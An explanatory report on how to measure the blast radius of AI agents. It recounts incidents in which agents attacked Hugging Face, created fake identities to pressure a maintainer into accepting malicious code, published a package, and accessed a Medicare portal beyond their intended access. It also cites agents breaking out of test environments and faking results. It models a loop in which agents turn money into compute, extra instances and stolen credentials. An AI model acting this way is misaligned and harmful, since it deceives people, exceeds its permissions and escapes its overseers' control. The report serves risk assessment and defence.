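A large fraction of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. METR does not know why. Each agent had a limited budget for its task, and an operator could use such budgets to cap how much a fleet does. But the agents that stopped together came from two batches with different start times, so it seems unlikely that they all ran out of budget. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the attack on 20 July.

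In AISI's tests, people outside the institute prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code even though the agent had created fake identities to press for its approval. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI writes that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first security alert, but by then the agents had been acting against real targets for about three days.

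The registry's automatic security checks removed the package that Mythos 5 had published. Until then, 15 systems an hour had run it. At that rate, it would have reached 360 systems in a day, though the rate might have slowed or grown. Anthropic did not notice any of the three incidents until its review in late July, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed either.

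Nobody interrupted the agent in the Medicare portal. According to BOL News, OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event, by writing to a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal. The government's systems had not detected the access. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that suggest delays within the government too.

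An inspector could therefore have found a useful upper limit on the damage in advance for only two of the five events. For CrowdStrike, the limit was the number of computers with the program, and for the Medicare portal, it was the number of files in storage. Both are counts of what the software could damage. In the other three, at Hugging Face and in the Anthropic and AISI tests, the outcome depended on how soon someone closed a route or refused a request.

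### How much five cases can support

These five are not a random sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation also reported unsanctioned behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models in these tests sometimes compromised other organisations' systems. Anthropic found its cases only because it looked for them, and a developer that has not looked would have nothing to disclose.

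The setting probably made break-ins more likely than in everyday use, because most of these agents were working on hacking tests with their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. But the testers had no reason to give agents bank accounts, customer databases or machinery, so agents that companies use for real work may be able to do more damage.

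The small harm in the 2026 cases also reveals little about the worst case. None of the published accounts describes deaths or a large financial loss. If a share q of all incidents were that severe, the chance of seeing none in four randomly chosen incidents would be

(1 − q)⁴

The chance that four incidents would all be mild stays above 5% until the share of severe incidents reaches about 53%. By the usual statistical standard, four mild incidents are therefore compatible with half of all incidents being severe. That share is implausibly high, but these cases can't rule it out, and the sample is weaker still because it includes only incidents that companies disclosed.

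The failures are better evidence. Agents went beyond their intended access in three separate cases, and finding more incidents in which they stayed within it would not make that access a reliable ceiling. The damage figures could still rise, because Australia's investigation was open in late September and both Anthropic and AISI have said they want METR to review their incidents independently.

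## Can the measures be combined into one number?

The most energy a tank of propane can release is the mass of the fuel times the energy in each kilogram, and neither quantity is enough alone. Each of the five candidate measures for AI may fail on its own for the same reason, so multiplying them together could work better. Banks already multiply several quantities to estimate how much they will lose on loans, and Nagaraj and Lee have adapted this method to AI agents.

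### Borrowing the formula for bad loans

Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank safety, a bank calculates

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed at default

If a borrower owes $1 million and has a 2% chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose 40% of the debt, the expected loss is $8,000. The version for an agent is

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

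The probability depends on how long the agent works without a check. If each step independently has a chance h of going wrong, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps:

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h = 0.001, the probability is 63% over 1,000 steps and 86% over 2,000. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the probability when h is small, but the formula always gives less than double. For example, ten steps give 0.996% and twenty give 1.98%.

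Severity given harm is the size of the damage times the share that nobody undoes. Suppose an agent can reach 2,000 customer accounts and a mistake does $50 of damage to each. Staff notice 90% of such mistakes in time and can repair 80% of those, so they undo 72% of the damage on average. The severity is then $14 per account. If the agent takes 1,000 steps, its expected harm is 63% × $14 × 2,000, or about $17,700.

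This agent could do at most $100,000 of damage, if it makes the mistake and nobody repairs anything. An agent that is a hundred times less likely to make the mistake but can reach 200,000 accounts has the same expected harm, $17,700, but could do $10 million of damage. Expected harm is useful for setting a budget, but it isn't an upper limit on the damage.

Even an average is hard to obtain. Nagaraj and Lee point out that harmful actions are rare and attackers keep changing their methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide to h. Their parameters here are again illustrative.

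### When everything goes wrong together

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an attack worsens all three at once, because the attacker makes the agent misbehave, hides the evidence and gains access to more systems. The table uses settings from their simulation, in which each session has 12 steps that could do harm and attacks affect 3% of sessions.

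| | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action per step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of a harmful action in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the damage that nobody undoes | 15% | 75% |
| Blast radius, relative to an ordinary session | 1 | 2.5 |
| Product of the last three rows | 0.007 | 1.7 |

An attacked session has about 240 times the expected harm of an ordinary one. Averaging each factor over all sessions and then multiplying gives 0.013. Multiplying within each type of session and then averaging gives 0.058, 4.5 times as much.

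The gap is smaller in the full simulation, which also includes large transfers that nobody can reverse. The product of the averages is $838 per session, and the true average is $1,775. Even the true average doesn't show how large the worst losses are. One session in a thousand loses more than $373,000, and attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

### Nothing plays the role of bank capital

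Banks cover their expected losses by charging more interest. They also hold capital, which is money from shareholders, to survive much larger losses. The Basel formula sets the amount of capital so that losses should exceed it in only 0.1% of cases. A single total works because a dollar of capital can offset a dollar of loss on any loan.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, and that a single number can't describe their risk. One session might leak passwords, send money to the wrong person and break a regulation. There is no agreed rate for converting a leaked record into dollars, and choosing one would hide a value judgement in the calculation.

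Safeguards aren't interchangeable the way dollars are. A company with too few backups can't fix the problem by hiring more people to review its agents' actions. Some harm is also irreversible, no matter how large the reserve fund.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate the set of safeguard combinations that keep each kind of harm within the owner's limits, rather than a single number. In a simulation with two safeguards, human review and the ability to reverse actions, 53% of the combinations were acceptable. When the attacker was 1.5 times as strong, 38% were. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversibility made a combination acceptable.

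Sometimes the set is empty, and an owner can find this out with one line of arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a chance p of making an irreversible transfer of at least θ (theta) dollars in a session. If p is smaller than s, the share of sessions that count as the worst, the average loss in those sessions is at least

θ × p / s

With θ = $50,000, p = 0.59% and s = 1%, this is $29,500. If the owner will accept an average loss of only $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions, the agent is unacceptable however many backups the owner buys. This assumes that reviewers can't stop the transfer, but if they stopped 90% of such transfers, the figure would still be $2,950, above the owner's limit. The remaining option is to prevent the loss by taking away the agent's ability to make transfers of that size.

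A low probability per session can still lead to many irreversible transfers if there are enough sessions. With review alone, the simulated agent made an irreversible transfer in about 0.066% of sessions, which was within the owner's limit of 0.1%. At a million sessions a year, that rate would produce about 660 transfers.

### Why regulators and insurers want a score anyway

These objections don't remove the need to choose. A regulator with ten inspectors and a thousand systems has to decide which to inspect first, and an insurer has to quote a premium in dollars. If the regulator sends an inspector to a hospital's agent instead of a bank's, it has compared medical harm with financial harm, whether or not it wrote down how it weighed them. A published score at least lets other people criticise the comparison.

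Nagaraj and Lee also accept some ranking. They suggest that companies keep a register of their agents and grade each by how long it works without a check, how reversible its actions are, and how large its blast radius is. The grade would determine which safeguards the agent needs.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which developers estimate the likelihood and severity of specific scenarios, independent experts audit the estimates, and a regulator compares them with limits it set beforehand. They argue that a capability score can only be an input to such an estimate, because it isn't in units of harm. They also reviewed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A regulator could therefore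 use a score to rank most systems and still ban some actions outright.

### What the existing schemes measure

Several groups have published schemes for rating AI systems that define severity differently. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has one for agents, and version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the scheme starts from version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. It then raises the severity for features such as the agent's autonomy and the range of tools it can use, and gives a result between 0 and 10. OWASP calls the document a "living framework" and expects to revise it.

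The severity input is therefore a rating of the flaw, not a number of people or dollars. CVSS grades the loss of secrecy only as none, low or high, so a leak of a thousand medical records and a leak of a billion can receive the same grade. The scores are good enough for a team deciding which flaw to fix first, but they can't be added up, since two flaws rated 9 don't make an 18.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, break severity into parts. They vary six features of a situation:

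- how harmful the action itself is
- how many people or things it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how many other systems depend on the target
- whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can reverse it afterwards

One study changed one feature at a time in 157 records of agents using tools, which produced 1,249 test cases, and asked 20 models what they would do next. It reports a rate of unsafe actions for each feature, not a combined severity score.

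One of their findings shows that probability and severity, the two factors in the multiplication formula, aren't independent. When they removed the chance to stop an action beforehand, 52% of the cases that models had handled safely became unsafe. An analyst would normally treat a missing check as increasing severity, because more mistakes take effect, but here it also increased the share of unsafe actions. Part of the increase may come from the definition of "unsafe", since an action that was safe because somebody would review it becomes unsafe when nobody will. Either way, an analyst can't estimate the probability without knowing about the check.

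Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, come closest to measuring severity as a safety engineer would. Probabilistic risk assessment gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. The assessor writes a scenario as a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities, for example

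P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

If these were 50%, 2% and 10%, the result would be one in a thousand. The assessor then places the scenario on two scales. Harm Severity Levels run from 1 to 6 and cover deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Likelihood Levels run from 8, for a probability of one in ten or more, down to 0, for less than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair into a Risk Level from 0 to 9.

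The tool's overall result is the highest Risk Level of any scenario, because an average would let many mild scenarios hide a terrible one. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that reducing a system to one number loses critical information, so their report also gives results for separate categories such as public health and critical infrastructure. The tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing when they published the paper.

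Its severity input is an assessor's estimate of what would happen in a scenario, based on past events, simulations, the number of users or expert judgement. This is much closer to a measure of deaths and financial losses than a CVSS score is, but it only covers scenarios that someone has thought of.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of scoring it. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm and whether it spreads beyond the people involved. These descriptions keep more information than scores would, but a regulator can't use them to rank a thousand risks.

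### Ten thousand small budgets or one dam gate

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company runs 10,000 agents that can each spend $10 on refunds, and another runs a single agent that has no money but controls the gate of the one-cubic-kilometre reservoir, which stores about 490,000 gigajoules. An assessor scores both systems on the number of instances, the dollars each instance can spend and the gigajoules within reach. On each measure, a value of one or less scores 1, and each full factor of ten above one adds a point.

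| | 10,000 refund agents | One gate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 5 | 1 |
| Money per instance | 2 | 1 |
| Energy within reach | 1 | 6 |
| Product of the scores | 10 | 6 |
| Largest single score | 5 | 6 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the refund agents as more dangerous, although together they can lose only $100,000. Taking the largest score ranks the gate agent higher, which is more sensible because the reservoir could drown people. Multiplying goes wrong because having one instance and no money lowers the gate agent's score, although it needs neither more copies nor money to open the gate. Multiplication makes sense when the harm requires every factor, as a fire needs both fuel and a flame.

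The assessor's choice of where the scale starts matters as much as the method, and neither physics nor finance determines it. If the energy scale started at one kiloton of TNT instead of one gigajoule, the gate agent would score 3 for energy, and the refund agents would rank higher by both methods. If it started at one kilojoule, the gate agent would score 12 and rank higher by both methods.

A plain list avoids this problem, but it can rank one system above another only if the first scores at least as high on every line. Here the refund agents score higher on two lines and the gate agent on one, so the list can't rank them. It does let a reader see the gate immediately.

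Taking the largest score ignores combinations, such as permission to read confidential documents together with permission to send email. Wisakanto and colleagues' method can account for combinations because it takes the maximum over scenarios, and one scenario can involve both permissions. But their maximum is the same whether a system has one scenario or fifty at Risk Level 7.

### Money buys instances, and instances find money

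A better formula wouldn't remove the main obstacle, which is that an agent, unlike propane, may be able to turn one quantity into another. For example, it could use money to rent computing power, run more instances on it, have those instances search for credentials, and use the credentials to get into accounts with money in them.

Nagaraj and Lee address a related problem by adapting another idea from banking. A customer may owe $40 and be able to borrow $60 more. If the bank expects a customer in trouble to draw 75% of the unused credit, it counts the loan as $85. Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar "capability conversion factor" for permissions that an agent holds but doesn't normally use. For the agent that used ten of its 1,000 permissions in a normal year, a factor of 10% would put the blast radius at 109 permissions, and only a factor of 100% would give the ceiling of 1,000. The factor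 covers dormant permissions but not money that turns into computing power.

A simple model shows what the full loop can do. Let G be the number of dollars the agents gain for each dollar they spend:

G = instance-days per dollar × credentials found per instance-day × dollars per credential

An instance-day is one instance running for one day. Suppose the agents start with $1,000 and rent H100 chips at $48 a day each, with 15 instances on each chip. The money pays for about 312 instance-days. If one instance in a thousand finds a working credential each day, and each credential gives access to $10,000, the agents gain $3,125 on average. G is therefore about 3.1.

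An inspector who checked the wallet on the first morning would have recorded $1,000. But if the agents spent everything they gained on more chips, they would have about $298,000 after five days and $89 million after ten. In practice they would run short of chips or unprotected accounts, or somebody would notice.

Now suppose only one instance in 5,000 finds a credential each day. G falls to about 0.63, the money shrinks with every round, and the agents spend a total of

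$1,000 / (1 − 0.625) ≈ $2,700

on average before it runs out. The inspector would record the same $1,000 in both cases. The outcome depends on whether G is above or below 1, just as an outbreak among agents depends on the branching ratio. Even the $2,700 isn't a ceiling, because one lucky find on the first day would bring in $10,000.

None of the incidents in the previous section involved an agent completing this loop, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face did find other people's credentials. The nearest thing to a measured G comes from Xiao and colleagues' search for new flaws in smart contracts, where the flaws GPT-5 found were worth about 1.06 times what the search cost. That was a simulation with a 2025 model. A thief could also rob each contract only once, so the same search wouldn't pay a second time.

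Because G is a product, reducing any one of its factors far enough breaks the loop. In the example, a company that removed 90% of its exposed passwords would cut G from 3.1 to 0.31. But a newer model ten times better at finding the remaining ones would bring it back to 3.1.

A factor of zero is safer than a small one, since no improvement in the model can raise it. For example, an agent can't buy computing power with a wallet that pays only approved billers if none of them is a cloud company. An agent that finds a credential can't use it if it works only for the agent it was issued to.

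Restricting the agents' wallet would not stop them if they stole the password to a cloud account, which could give them chips without any payment. To keep them from using those chips to run more copies of the model, its developer could keep the weights on its own servers and limit the number of instances it runs for anyone. Agents with stolen money or cloud accounts could then get as many chips as they liked, but they would have no copy of the model to run on them. They could still run ordinary programs or a different model whose weights are public.
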